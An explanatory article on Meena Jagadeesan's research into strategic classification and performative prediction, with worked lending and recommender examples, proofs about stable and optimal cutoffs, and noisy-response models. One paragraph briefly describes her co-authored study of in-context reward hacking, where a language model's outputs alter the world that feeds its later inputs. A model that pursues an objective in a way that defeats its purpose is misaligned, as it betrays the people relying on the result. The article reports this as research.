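# Meena Jagadeesan's work on strategic classification and performative prediction

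## How a deployed model changes its own data

People who build machine learning models usually assume that the data a model is used on will resemble the data it was trained on. That assumption tends to fail when the model is used to make decisions about people, because they react to those decisions. If a bank lends based on credit scores, applicants have a reason to raise their scores, and soon they no longer resemble the applicants in the bank's training data. When a traffic app reports that a road is clear, drivers take that road. Strategic classification and performative prediction are two bodies of theory that deal with this feedback loop. Meena Jagadeesan, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, co-wrote the two papers discussed here.

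The lender and the operator of the traffic app have different problems, and roughly speaking each paper addresses one of them. A lender knows a good deal about why applicants change their features. They want the loan, and changing takes money or effort. But the lender lacks a believable account of how well they do it. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue that the usual account, in which everyone knows the rule exactly and responds perfectly, leads to brittle conclusions. They propose that people instead respond to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The operator of a traffic app may have no account of how people react. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) point out that it is hard to foresee the travel times a forecasting system will produce without switching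 it on. The operator therefore has to learn by deploying models, and every bad one does damage. The paper studies how to find a good model while keeping the total damage low.

### Gaming a classifier

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so in theory an admissions model should use it. But books are cheap, and parents who learn that the number matters can buy a few hundred and never open them. The number then becomes a poor predictor of success. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people target it.

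The paper turns the problem into a game with two players. Jury publishes a classifier f, which labels each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant sees f and may change a person's features from x to y, at a cost c(x, y), so as to maximize

f(y) − c(x, y).

A rejected person gains 2 by going from −1 to +1, so they move to the lowest-cost accepted point if getting there costs less than 2, and otherwise stay put. Jury wants the label on the changed features to match the truth about the original ones, since buying books without reading them doesn't make anyone a better student. Because Jury moves first and can predict the response, its best classifier allows for the gaming, for instance by requiring more books. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game.

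Finding that best classifier can be hard. Hardt and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms for "separable" costs, which include the books example, where the cost of a move is the price of the extra books. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best classifier well is NP-hard, so an efficient method almost certainly doesn't exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time method finds even a local optimum in every case, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

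### Dropping the game, keeping the reaction

The worry that a prediction can change the outcome it predicts is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer in 1954. Suppose that publishing a prediction p between 0 and 1 leads to an outcome R(p) in the same range. If R is continuous, then R(p) = p for some p, and that prediction comes true even after everyone has read it.

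Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction. Their framework has a model with parameters θ, a data point z (typically a person's features and outcome), and a loss ℓ(z; θ) that measures how badly the model does on z. The new object is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying θ. The map can cover changes in people's features, their outcomes, or both. It doesn't specify the mechanism behind those changes, and the framework has no Contestant or cost function. The distribution depends only on θ, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution, whatever happened in between.

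The natural score for a model is then its performative risk, the expected loss of θ on the data that θ itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ does two jobs, making the predictions and shaping the data. The decoupled performative risk pulls them apart. It is the expected loss of one model, θ′, on the data brought about by deploying another, θ:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ).

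When the two models are the same, DPR(θ, θ) = PR(θ). The distinction matters in practice because a lender can estimate DPR(last year's rule, new rule) from last year's files alone, but it needs PR(new rule), which can't generally be determined from those files.

Most organizations deal with shifting data by retraining. They fit the best model to the data produced by the last deployed model, deploy the result, and do it again:

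θₖ₊₁ = the θ′ that minimizes DPR(θₖ, θ′).

If the process comes to rest, it does so at a stable point, a model that is already the best one for the data it brings about:

DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) for every θ′.

A performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk of all:

PR(θ) ≤ PR(θ′) for every θ′.

The stable point performs best when every model is tested on the data that the stable point produces, whereas the optimum performs best when each model is tested on the data that model would produce. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the two conditions are equivalent, which is why ordinary machine learning doesn't need the distinction.

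How much it matters depends partly on how strongly the data react. The usual measure is the sensitivity ε, a bound on how far the distribution moves per unit of change in the model:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance the data must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. When ε = 0, nobody reacts. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest treating ε as proportional to a traffic app's number of users. When people game a classifier, ε grows as their features get easier to manipulate.

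Sensitivity also determines whether retraining is guaranteed to converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a unique stable point if the sensitivity ε is less than μ/β. Here μ measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the model changes (its strong convexity), and β measures how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data. Similar models produce similar data, and similar data have similar best fits, so under this condition each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/μ, which is less than 1. The guarantee no longer holds if any of the three requirements (on the curvature, the gradient or the sensitivity) is removed.

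### A recommender that moves taste

A small example shows how stable and optimal come apart. It is an invention for illustration and appears in none of the papers.

A recommender sets a promotion level θ for a genre of video. Promotion changes the audience's taste for the genre to z = 1 + 0.2θ. The recommender's loss is θ²/2 − zθ, where the first term is a penalty that grows with the square of promotion and the second is a benefit equal to taste times promotion. The loss is negative when the benefit exceeds the penalty.

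If the recommender starts with no promotion, taste is 1. For any fixed taste z the best promotion level is θ = z, so the first refit gives 1. Deploying that raises taste to 1.2, so the second refit gives 1.2. The next two refits give 1.24 and 1.248, and the sequence converges to 1.25, where taste is also 1.25 and refitting changes nothing. In this example ε = 0.2 and both μ and β equal 1, so by the theorem the gap to the stable point shrinks at least fivefold per round. Here it shrinks exactly fivefold, from 1.25 to 0.25, 0.05 and 0.01. The performative risk at the stable point is −0.781.

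Now put the formula for taste into the loss before minimizing. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = θ²/2 − (1 + 0.2θ)θ = 0.3θ² − θ,

and its lowest point is at θ = 1.667, where the risk is −0.833. The optimum promotes more than current taste seems to justify because it counts on moving taste.

The data collected at the stable point don't show that the optimal promotion level, 1.667, would do better. For an audience with taste 1.25, that level has a loss of −0.694, which is worse than the current −0.781. The loss would reach −0.833 only after deployment raised taste to 1.333. A recommender that started at the optimum would also move away from it if it kept retraining. The next refit would cut promotion to 1.333, with an apparent loss of −0.889, but the loss after deployment would be −0.8. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because what one hears in an echo chamber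 never challenges what one believes.

The gap between the stable and optimal models is small here, but it can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that stable models can have very poor performative risk. It adds that retraining leads only to stability, so a learner who wants the optimum has to anticipate how the model will change the data.

Whether one should want the optimum is another matter. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ, seen from a current model φ, into two parts:

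PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [PR(θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

Reducing the first part is learning, or fitting the data at hand, and reducing the second is steering, or pushing people toward data that suit the model better. In the example, with φ at the stable point, the optimum does worse at learning (−0.694) but more than makes up for it by steering (−0.139). "Optimal" in this literature always means optimal for whoever chose the loss. Here the optimum serves the recommender better by changing what the audience likes, and PR(θ) does not measure whether the audience is better off.

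### The two papers in Jagadeesan's work

In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that any of its available actions could cause. If the recommender above now promotes nothing and could raise θ to at most 2, its power is 0.4, the most it can shift taste. They prove that a firm with little performative power gains little from steering, so it can do nearly as well by fitting the data it has. In their model of strategic classification, a monopoly can have a lot of power, but two firms offering perfect substitutes can have none.

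Jagadeesan completed a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2025. The dissertation, *Steering Machine Learning Ecosystems of Interacting Agents* (Jagadeesan, 2025), also covers competing model providers and the people who make content for recommendation platforms. The University of Pennsylvania's *Our Faculty* page lists Jagadeesan as an assistant professor of computer and information science.

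Jagadeesan also co-wrote "Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking" (2024) with Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt. Reward hacking means pursuing a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. In this paper, the feedback loop occurs without retraining. The language model's parameters stay fixed, but its outputs alter the world, which supplies its later inputs. As in the two earlier papers, a deployed model's output affects the data it later receives.

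### Where the distribution map comes from

The recommender example supplied a formula for taste, but a real lender has to work out D(θ). The two frameworks differ mainly in what they assume about it. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), performative prediction assumes that the data shift smoothly, while strategic models start from people's utility functions. Strategic classification is the special case of performative prediction in which D(θ) arises from people spending effort or money to get a better decision.

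Economists have long built models by starting from individuals. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticized judging new policies by statistical relationships found in old data. Those relationships reflect how people behaved under the old policy, and they may not hold once a new policy gives people reason to behave differently. The lender's old files have the same weakness, since they describe applicants who were responding to the old rule. As Jagadeesan and colleagues recount, Lucas's critique fueled a program called microfoundations, which tried to forecast the behavior of whole economies from assumptions about what individuals do. Economists hoped that these forecasts would anticipate how people would respond to a new policy.

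The 2021 paper adopts both the word and the method. The method starts with the population before anyone has reacted, specifies how each person would change their features in response to θ, and adds up the results to get D(θ). If the assumptions about individuals are right, the lender can work out the consequences of a rule it has never used, and can search for the performative optimum before deploying a model. Without such assumptions, it has to deploy models to find out, as the traffic app does.

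Most work on strategic classification uses what the 2021 paper calls standard microfoundations, which assume that every person knows the decision rule exactly and responds in the way that maximizes benefit minus cost. The Contestant in the admissions game behaves this way. Behavioral economists have long doubted that real people do, and Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that in classification the assumption distorts both the predicted data and the rules a lender would derive from them.

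## Three problems with assuming perfectly rational people

In the standard model, each person faces the same choice as Contestant in the admissions game. With f(x′) now equal to 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, they pick the new features x′ that maximize

γf(x′) − c(x, x′).

Here γ is the value of acceptance to the person. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume only that the cost function c is continuous, is zero when the person changes nothing, and increases as they move further in the same direction. Even so, the model has problems when individual choices are added up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this a "micro-macro tension".

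The discussion below uses an example in which a lender scores applicants on a single feature. Half of the applicants would repay, and their scores follow a bell curve centered on 1. The other half wouldn't, and their scores follow a bell curve centered on 0. Both curves have a standard deviation of 0.33. A loan is worth γ = 1 to an applicant, and raising a score by some amount costs that same amount. The two groups are modeled on the simulations in the 2021 paper, but the reward, the cost and the results calculated from them are illustrative and don't appear in any of the papers. If applicants didn't react to the cutoff, the lender's best cutoff would be 0.5, and it would misjudge 6.5% of them.

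### A spike and an empty stretch

Suppose the lender announces a cutoff of 0.5. An applicant at 0.2 can get a loan worth 1 by paying 0.3, so they move to exactly 0.5. Going on to 0.6 would cost more and gain nothing. An applicant at −0.7 would have to pay 1.2, more than the loan is worth, so they stay where they are. The 47% of applicants who started between −0.5 and 0.5 all move to exactly 0.5, leaving that range empty.

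Proposition 1 of the 2021 paper generalizes this to any number of features. Anyone who moved past the boundary of the accepted region could have moved in the same direction, stopped at the boundary, and been accepted with less effort. Everyone who moves therefore lands on the boundary. In a continuous population, the share of people on the boundary starts at zero, so once a positive share moves there, the distribution is no longer continuous. Under the standard model, either the population doesn't react at all or its distribution has a spike.

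The hard cutoff causes this. If the size of the loan rose steadily with the score, people would still raise their scores, but they would have no reason to stop at one particular point.

Two obvious fixes don't work. The first is to let the cost of moving differ between people. This changes who moves, but those who do still go to the cutoff. The stretch just below the cutoff also still empties as long as the cost per point has an upper limit, because people there need only a tiny move. The second is to let people choose a response that is only approximately the best. They may then overshoot, which spreads out the spike, but they won't stop short. An applicant who moves from 0.45 to 0.49 has made most of the move and still has no loan, when another 0.01 would have gained them nearly the loan's full value of 1.

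Real distributions often lack the jumps that perfectly rational behavior would produce at a cutoff. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to FICO credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans, yet the distribution appears continuous and covers the whole range. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, so restaurants have a reason to post fake reviews that push them over a rounding point. In 2012 Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder found no significant jump in the distribution of ratings at those points.

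A smooth distribution does not by itself show that people respond imperfectly, though. Jagadeesan and colleagues grant that the FICO data could lack a jump for many reasons. For instance, lenders may have used different cutoffs or looked at more than the score. Proposition 1 also makes an exception for populations in which nobody moves. If most restaurants find fake reviews too risky, the standard model also predicts no jump. So these cases are evidence against perfect responses only to the extent that people were responding.

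New York's high school exit exams are a better test case for the standard model, because scores once bunched just above the cutoffs. Thomas Dee and colleagues found that teachers caused this by raising scores to just above the cutoff while grading. The bunching disappeared after reforms to the grading procedure around 2012. Students presumably still wanted to pass, but they couldn't choose their exact scores. The standard model seems to fit the teachers, who knew the cutoff and controlled the scores, but not the students.

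The evidence closest to individual behavior comes from an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). An app tracked how participants used their phones, and in one of its weekly challenges they could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income. The rule behind the guess added 0.625 US cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. Participants who weren't told the rule made 6.6 fewer calls and sent 14.4 more texts on average, both of which lower the payment. Those who could see the rule made 11.8 more calls and sent 15.7 fewer texts. The standard errors are between 9 and 17, so none of these four changes is clearly different from zero.

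The experiment shows that people given the exact rule respond noisily. Jagadeesan and colleagues read too much into it when they take it as evidence that people both overshoot and undershoot a decision boundary, even when they know the rule. The app paid per action, so participants had no cutoff to fall short of, and the wide margins may partly reflect how much anyone's phone use varies from week to week.

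It also produced a result in the rational model's favor. The researchers built a second set of decision rules that assumed people optimize, using costs of manipulation estimated from the participants' own behavior. A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), reports that disclosing such a rule worsened its performance by 9.3%, against 23% for rules that ignored manipulation. So a model can be wrong about individuals and still be useful on average, at least when rewards rise smoothly, though getting the average right may not be enough when there is a hard cutoff.

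### Retraining that never settles

A lender's retraining is sensitive to the data right around the cutoff, where the standard model predicts a spike and an empty stretch. Jagadeesan and colleagues study this with one feature and a cutoff, assuming that a higher score always means a higher chance of being qualified. They also relax the definition of a stable point. A threshold is locally stable if it is a local minimum of the error rate on the data it produces, or a point where that error rate is flat, which roughly means that no small adjustment helps.

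When everyone responds perfectly, such thresholds exist. In the lending example, they are all the cutoffs from 1 upward. At a cutoff of 1, the people in the spike started out between 0 and 1, and half of them would repay, so the lender gains nothing by raising the cutoff just above the spike to reject them. It also gains nothing by lowering the cutoff slightly, because nobody is left just below it.

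Now suppose that a share p of applicants, chosen at random, never react. Proposition 2 shows that no locally stable threshold exists for any p strictly between 0 and 1, because the lender can always do better by moving the cutoff slightly. The people who never react remain in the stretch just below the cutoff, which everyone else has left. If the cutoff is above 0.5, those just below it are more likely than not to repay, so the lender gains by lowering it a little to let them in, without changing the decision on anyone who reacts. If the cutoff is 0.5 or lower, the spike consists mostly of people who won't repay, so the lender gains by raising the cutoff just above it.

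Full retraining then cycles. With p = 0.01 and a starting cutoff of 0.5, the applicants who react pile up at 0.5. Most of them wouldn't repay, so the refit puts the cutoff just above them. Once the lender deploys the new cutoff, they pile up there instead, and the next refit raises it again. With each small rise, the lowest scorers drop out because the loan is no longer worth the cost, so a larger share of those who remain would repay. When the cutoff is just below 1, nearly half of them would repay, and the lender gains almost nothing by rejecting them.

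At that point the lender's choice of cutoff depends on the 1% who never react. Those among them with scores between 0.5 and 1 would mostly repay, and on the current data the lender can admit them without adding errors on anyone else by lowering the cutoff to 0.5. This appears to reduce the error rate by 0.2 percentage points. But the other 99% respond to the new cutoff too, so the error rate rises from 25% to 46%, and the cutoff starts climbing again.

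According to Proposition 2, the top of the retraining cycle gets higher as p, the share of people who never react, shrinks. In the example it is about 0.82 when p is 70% and just under 1 when p is 1%, so the swings are widest when the standard model is almost exactly right. Jagadeesan and colleagues ran a simulation with 100,000 people, half from each of two Gaussian groups, and plotted 300 rounds of retraining. The threshold converged when everyone reacted but oscillated substantially when 1% did not. Retraining by small gradient steps isn't an alternative here, because the error rate jumps at the spike and has no gradient there.

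None of this contradicts the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues that retraining converges when sensitivity is low, because that theorem requires a loss that curves upward, and counting mistakes doesn't give one. The hard cutoff matters again here. Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining with people who respond perfectly and a reward that rises in proportion to their features, and retraining slowly approached the performance of a rule that anticipated manipulation from the start. The squared error was 3,961 when people first manipulated their features in response to the initial rule, 8.4 after two rounds of retraining and 1.96 after a thousand, compared with 1.94 for the rule that anticipated manipulation.

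A real lender probably shouldn't worry much about the loop, since it requires a lender that refits exactly and will move its cutoff by half a point to gain 0.2 percentage points. In the example, if the lender capped the size of each change, its cutoff would hover near 1 and never fall back to 0.5. The result is a bigger problem for anyone using the standard model to predict what retraining will do, because its prediction reverses if 1% of people don't behave as assumed, and no one could rule out a departure that small.

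### The strictest cutoff of all

The lender could also skip retraining and use the model to calculate the performative optimum directly. Whether that is good for the applicants depends on how high the resulting cutoff is. The 2021 paper measures this by the social burden, a concept from Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. It is the average cost that people who deserve a positive decision must pay to get one:

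Burden(θ) = E[ min { c(x, x′) : f_θ(x′) = 1 } | y = 1 ],

where y = 1 marks the people who deserve a positive decision. The measure counts the cheapest route to acceptance for each of them, whether or not they would take it.

Milli and colleagues proved that, in the standard model, any cutoff that makes an institution more accurate than the cutoff that ignores gaming also raises the social burden. The burden can also fall unevenly. Among borrowers in their FICO data who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Assuming that each extra point is equally hard for everyone to gain, they calculated that a higher cutoff widens the gap in burden between the two groups.

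Jagadeesan and colleagues ask a different question: how does the burden depend on the model of behavior that the lender believes? They compare all models that satisfy two conditions, which they call Property 1:

- Nobody spends more on changing their features than acceptance is worth to them.
- Nobody who is accepted at one threshold is rejected at a lower one.

Another technical assumption is that people with the same features respond in the same way on average, whether or not they are qualified. The class includes people who respond perfectly, people who never react, and the imperfect responders of the noisy response model that the 2021 paper later proposes. By Proposition 3, the standard model leads to the highest optimal threshold in this class. Because a higher threshold is never easier to reach, the standard model also leads to the highest social burden (Corollary 4), though other models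 may tie with it.

The lending example shows why. If everyone responds perfectly, the optimal cutoff is 1.5, because an applicant who starts at 0.5 then has to spend exactly 1, the value of the loan, to get in. Only applicants who start at 0.5 or higher get in, so the lender accepts the same people it would have accepted if nobody had reacted. Under any other model in the class, a cutoff of 1.5 still keeps out everyone who starts below 0.5, since they would have to spend more than the loan is worth. Raising the cutoff further can only shut out people who started above 0.5, who are more likely than not to repay, so the lender has no reason to go above 1.5 under any of these models.

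| Cutoff | Social burden | Error rate if everyone responds perfectly | Error rate if nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 47% | 6.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.13 | 25% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 6.5% | 47% |

Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the burden from about 0.01 to 0.51, or half the value of the loan. About 87% of qualified applicants must now spend effort to get a loan they would have received without any at the lower cutoff. The burden is much lower at the stable cutoff of 1, and Milli and colleagues give this as a reason to choose a stable cutoff over the optimal one. But the cutoff of 1 is no longer stable when 1% of applicants never react.

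The theorem alone doesn't show that the standard model is false or that a lender shouldn't use it. One practical argument against using it is that if people respond less than perfectly, the model can set the cutoff too high, so the lender makes more mistakes and qualified people have to do more to be approved. The bottom right cell of the table shows the extreme case, where the lender turns away more than nine in ten qualified applicants to guard against gaming that never happens. This argument doesn't require any ethical premise, but it depends on how people actually behave, and the evidence above on that is mixed.

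Jagadeesan and colleagues also rely on what they call a "moral stance": among the models that meet the criteria for plausibility, a decision-maker shouldn't select the one that does the most harm to others. That seems reasonable when the evidence doesn't favor any of these models, but it is harder to defend when it does. If applicants did respond perfectly, a lender that assumed for their sake that nobody reacts would set the cutoff at 0.5 and misjudge 47% of them. A lender that cares about the burden on applicants can address it more directly, without distorting its beliefs about what they will do. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing the burden against accuracy and picking a cutoff somewhere between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate.

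## A model of people who respond imperfectly

A lender that stops assuming applicants are perfectly rational needs another model of how they respond. Jagadeesan and colleagues start with a framework general enough to cover nearly all the ways people can respond imperfectly. Each person has a response type t, and a response function Rₜ(x, θ) gives the features that a person of that type ends up with if they start at x and face the rule θ. People who never react are one type, and perfect responders are another. A mapping M assigns types to people, possibly at random, so two applicants with the same score can behave differently. The starting population and M together determine D(θ).

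On its own, this framework rules out almost nothing. The paper proves that for any distribution map, some choice of types reproduces it, provided that people's reactions don't change the share who are qualified. To rule out more, the framework needs restrictions on M. The paper proposes one for the population as a whole and one for individuals.

### Two requirements

The population-level requirement is aggregate smoothness: the derivative of DPR(θ, θ′) with respect to θ′ must exist and be continuous in both θ and θ′. With a single score and a cutoff, the derivative has a simple form:

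∂DPR(θ, θ′)/∂θ′ = q₁(θ′) − q₀(θ′).

Here q₁ and q₀ are the densities of qualified and unqualified people at θ′ after everyone has responded to θ. Raising the cutoff slightly rejects the people at the cutoff, which adds an error for each qualified person and removes one for each unqualified person. The standard model fails the requirement because its spike has no density.

By Theorem 5, aggregate smoothness guarantees a locally stable point. When the model is a single cutoff, the relevant derivative is that of the loss on the data the cutoff produces. Suppose a small move up lowers this loss at low cutoffs and a small move down lowers it at high ones. If the derivative is continuous, it must be zero at some cutoff in between, and that cutoff is locally stable. (If a small move up lowers the loss at every cutoff, the top of the allowed range is stable.) In the lending example with 1% of applicants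 who never react, the derivative jumped from negative to positive at 0.5 without passing through zero, which a continuous derivative cannot do. For models with many parameters, the proof applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to the map that takes a small gradient step. By that theorem, a continuous map from a compact, convex set into itself leaves some point unchanged.

The error rate also stays smooth when a share p of people never react, the case in which the standard model fails. It is then a weighted average of the error rate on those people and the error rate on everyone else. If both have continuous derivatives, so does the average, and a stable point exists for every p. This is Proposition 6, which assumes only that the error rate on the original, unreacting population is smooth.

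The theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining will reach the stable point, and a point where the error rate is flat isn't necessarily a good place to stop.

The first half of Property 1 is an individual-level requirement called the expenditure constraint, under which nobody spends more on changing their features than acceptance is worth to them. Someone too far from every cutoff under consideration therefore won't cross any of them, so the lender doesn't need to know how they would respond. In one dimension, the paper's bound on the number of responses the lender must observe scales with the square of the share of people who are close enough that they might cross a cutoff. If that share is a half, the bound is a quarter of what it would be if everyone were close enough.

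### Aiming at a slightly wrong cutoff

The paper's own candidate is noisy response. Each person perceives the rule θ as θ + η and responds perfectly to that:

Rₜ(x, θ) = the x′ that maximizes γf_{θ+η}(x′) − c(x, x′), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, and σ is their typical size. The idea comes from smoothed analysis, which adds small random perturbations to algorithms' inputs to explain why some algorithms run well in practice despite performing badly in the worst case. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave the source of the errors open. People may misunderstand the rule, be unable to see it, or lack full control over their own features.

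A person at 0.3 faces a cutoff of 0.6, with acceptance worth γ = 0.5 and a cost equal to the distance moved. A perfect responder moves 0.3 and is accepted. With noise of −0.05, the person believes the cutoff is 0.55, moves there and is rejected. With noise of +0.05, they move to 0.65 and are accepted, having moved 0.05 further than necessary. With noise of +0.25, they believe the cutoff is 0.85, and they don't move because the distance of 0.55 is more than acceptance is worth. If σ is 0.1, this person has a 48% chance of being accepted, a 50% chance of moving but falling short, and a 2% chance of not moving.

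It matters that the model adds noise to the target. Adding it to the final score would also smooth out the spike, but some people would spend more than acceptance is worth, and the scores of applicants with no hope of a loan would change for no reason.

Proposition 7 shows that with one feature and a cutoff rule, noisy response satisfies aggregate smoothness for any σ above zero. The spike spreads out, the empty stretch below it fills in, and a stable point exists even if some people never react. In the paper's retraining simulation, the large swings under the standard model subside. When the noise is small, the population is still sensitive to changes in θ. The full version of the paper bounds how fast the distribution moves as θ changes, and the bound is proportional to 1/σ. For losses that curve upward, the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues therefore applies only if σ is large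 enough.

### Where the best cutoff ends up

Noisy response satisfies Property 1, so its optimal cutoff can't exceed the standard model's. For one feature and a cost equal to distance, Corollary 8 shows that the social burden at the optimum is also strictly lower than in the standard model. In the lending example, suppose the lender lowers the cutoff slightly from the standard optimum of 1.5. It now admits more applicants who started above 0.5, either because they already clear the new cutoff or because the cutoff they perceive is now close enough to reach. Most of them would repay. It also admits a few who started just below 0.5, but they are nearly as likely to repay as not, so the lender loses almost nothing by admitting them.

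The paper uses simulations to show how far the burden falls as σ grows, and has no theorem for this. It describes the result as more noise leading to "more conservative optimal thresholds". The phrase means lower cutoffs here, which is confusing because a lender would call a high cutoff conservative.

The lending example behaves the same way. The noisy rows below are illustrative calculations, like the rest of that example.

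| How applicants respond | Best cutoff | Social burden | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | 0.5 | 0.01 | 6.5% |
| Noisy, σ = 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 19% |
| Noisy, σ = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 23% |
| Noisy, σ close to 0 | 1.0 | 0.13 | 25% |
| Everyone responds perfectly | 1.5 | 0.51 | 6.5% |

If σ is really 0.3, a lender that trusts the standard model and sets the cutoff at 1.5 misjudges 30% of applicants instead of 19%. So in this example, the better model helps both the lender and the applicants.

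But the last two rows differ in who gets in, although one has almost no noise and the other has none. However small the noise σ is, about half of the people who move fall short, because half of all errors are negative and a person who misses by 0.001 is rejected just like a person who misses by 0.1. Jagadeesan and colleagues present the standard model as the limit of noisy response as σ shrinks to zero, which is true for the distribution of scores but not for who gets in.

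The social burden doesn't include the money people spend on attempts that fall short or the money others waste by overshooting, so the burden figures for noisy populations are an incomplete measure of what applicants go through.

### Estimating σ without deploying anything

With the noisy response model, the lender only has to estimate one number, σ, and the cost function, instead of learning the whole distribution map. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest surveying a random sample of people about how they perceive the rule and inferring σ from the spread of their answers. They point to the field experiment in Kenya as a model for estimating costs. With both estimates, the lender can calculate D(θ) and choose a cutoff before deploying one.

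The paper also bounds what a wrong estimate costs. If the lender uses σ̃ in place of the true σ, its error rate exceeds the best achievable by at most

√(m·|σ² − σ̃²| / min(σ², σ̃²)),

where m is the number of features. The guarantee is very loose. With one feature and a true σ of 0.3, an estimate of 0.33 allows an excess of 46 percentage points. The real damage is probably much smaller, given that tripling σ from 0.1 to 0.3 in the lending example only moves the best cutoff from 0.94 to 0.83.

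A more basic weakness is that a survey measures only what people believe about the rule, while σ is also supposed to cover imperfect control over their own features. For example, a student who knows the pass mark exactly can still miss it. But the survey would show whether the average answer is right, which the model assumes.

### Do the errors cancel out?

Suppose every applicant in the lending example underestimates the cutoff by 0.05, with no other noise. Everyone who moves falls short, so the lender's best cutoff is 0.5, as if nobody had reacted. If they all overestimate it by 0.05, everyone who moves gets a loan, and the best cutoff is 1.45. In both cases, a lender that knows about the error misjudges only 6.5% of applicants. A small shared error can therefore move the best cutoff across almost the whole range between the two extremes in the table. Errors that differ from person to person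 put the best cutoff in the middle and cause the lender to make many more mistakes.

The stability results still hold under bias, because a bell curve centered somewhere other than zero is just as smooth. The standard cutoff also remains the strictest, as long as nobody overspends. However, bias changes the cutoff that the lender should choose.

A noisy responder doesn't know that their guess is noisy. A sensible person who did know would bias their response upward by leaving a margin above their best guess. Falling short would lose them the whole loan, while the margin takes little extra effort. With γ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the best margin is about 0.17, which raises the chance of success from roughly 50% to 95%. A population of such people would look much more like the standard model than like noisy response.

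User studies point to another kind of bias. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people to advise a relative on splitting ten hours between the parts of a college application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. A bar chart showed the true weight of each part. The first four hours spent on a part added 5 points each to its score, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each. When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 participants found an optimal split, but when they were unequal, only 6 of 48 did. In the unequal cases, the optimal split gave the most important part 8 hours. Participants gave it 2.1 hours too few when there were two parts and 4.1 too few when there were four.

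Ebrahimi and colleagues explain this by a known distortion in which people underweight what matters most and overweight what matters least. The task itself may have produced some of this pattern. With four unequal parts, the least important one deserved no time, so participants could only err by giving it too much. They were also paid by the hour, and the problem was hypothetical and had no cutoff. Still, random error that averages to zero describes their behavior poorly. Ebrahimi and colleagues also prove that such biases can help or hurt the firm. If the people who fall short are mostly qualified, the firm would have done better had everyone gamed perfectly.

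People can also make the same errors because they get the same advice. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings who asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 where to put their effort. The chatbots weren't told the decision rule. In four settings, their advice raised scores by amounts broadly comparable to the theoretical best response. In hiring, for instance, scores rose by 0.31 with GPT-5 and 0.16 with GPT-4.1, against 0.27 in theory. The exception was loans, where the theoretical response raised the average score by 0.095 and advice from each of the three chatbots raised it by 0.010 or less. The loan rule rewarded having more real estate loans, and the theoretical response put most of the effort into that. GPT-5 put almost none into it and advised people to cut their debts and raise their incomes, which is what most people would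 guess a lender wants. Xie and colleagues conclude that the theoretical model is a reasonable stand-in for advised behavior on average, and in most of their settings it is. But when the rule is strange, everyone who consults the same chatbot is likely to be wrong in the same way, which no value of σ can represent.

Out-of-date information has a similar effect. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. After a lender raises its cutoff to a new high, they all aim too low. Shao and colleagues prove that hiding the rule can backfire by increasing the worst-case number of classification mistakes, by a factor that can grow with the length of people's memory. People's errors would fade if the lender stopped changing its rule, so they matter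 less at a stable point than on the way there.

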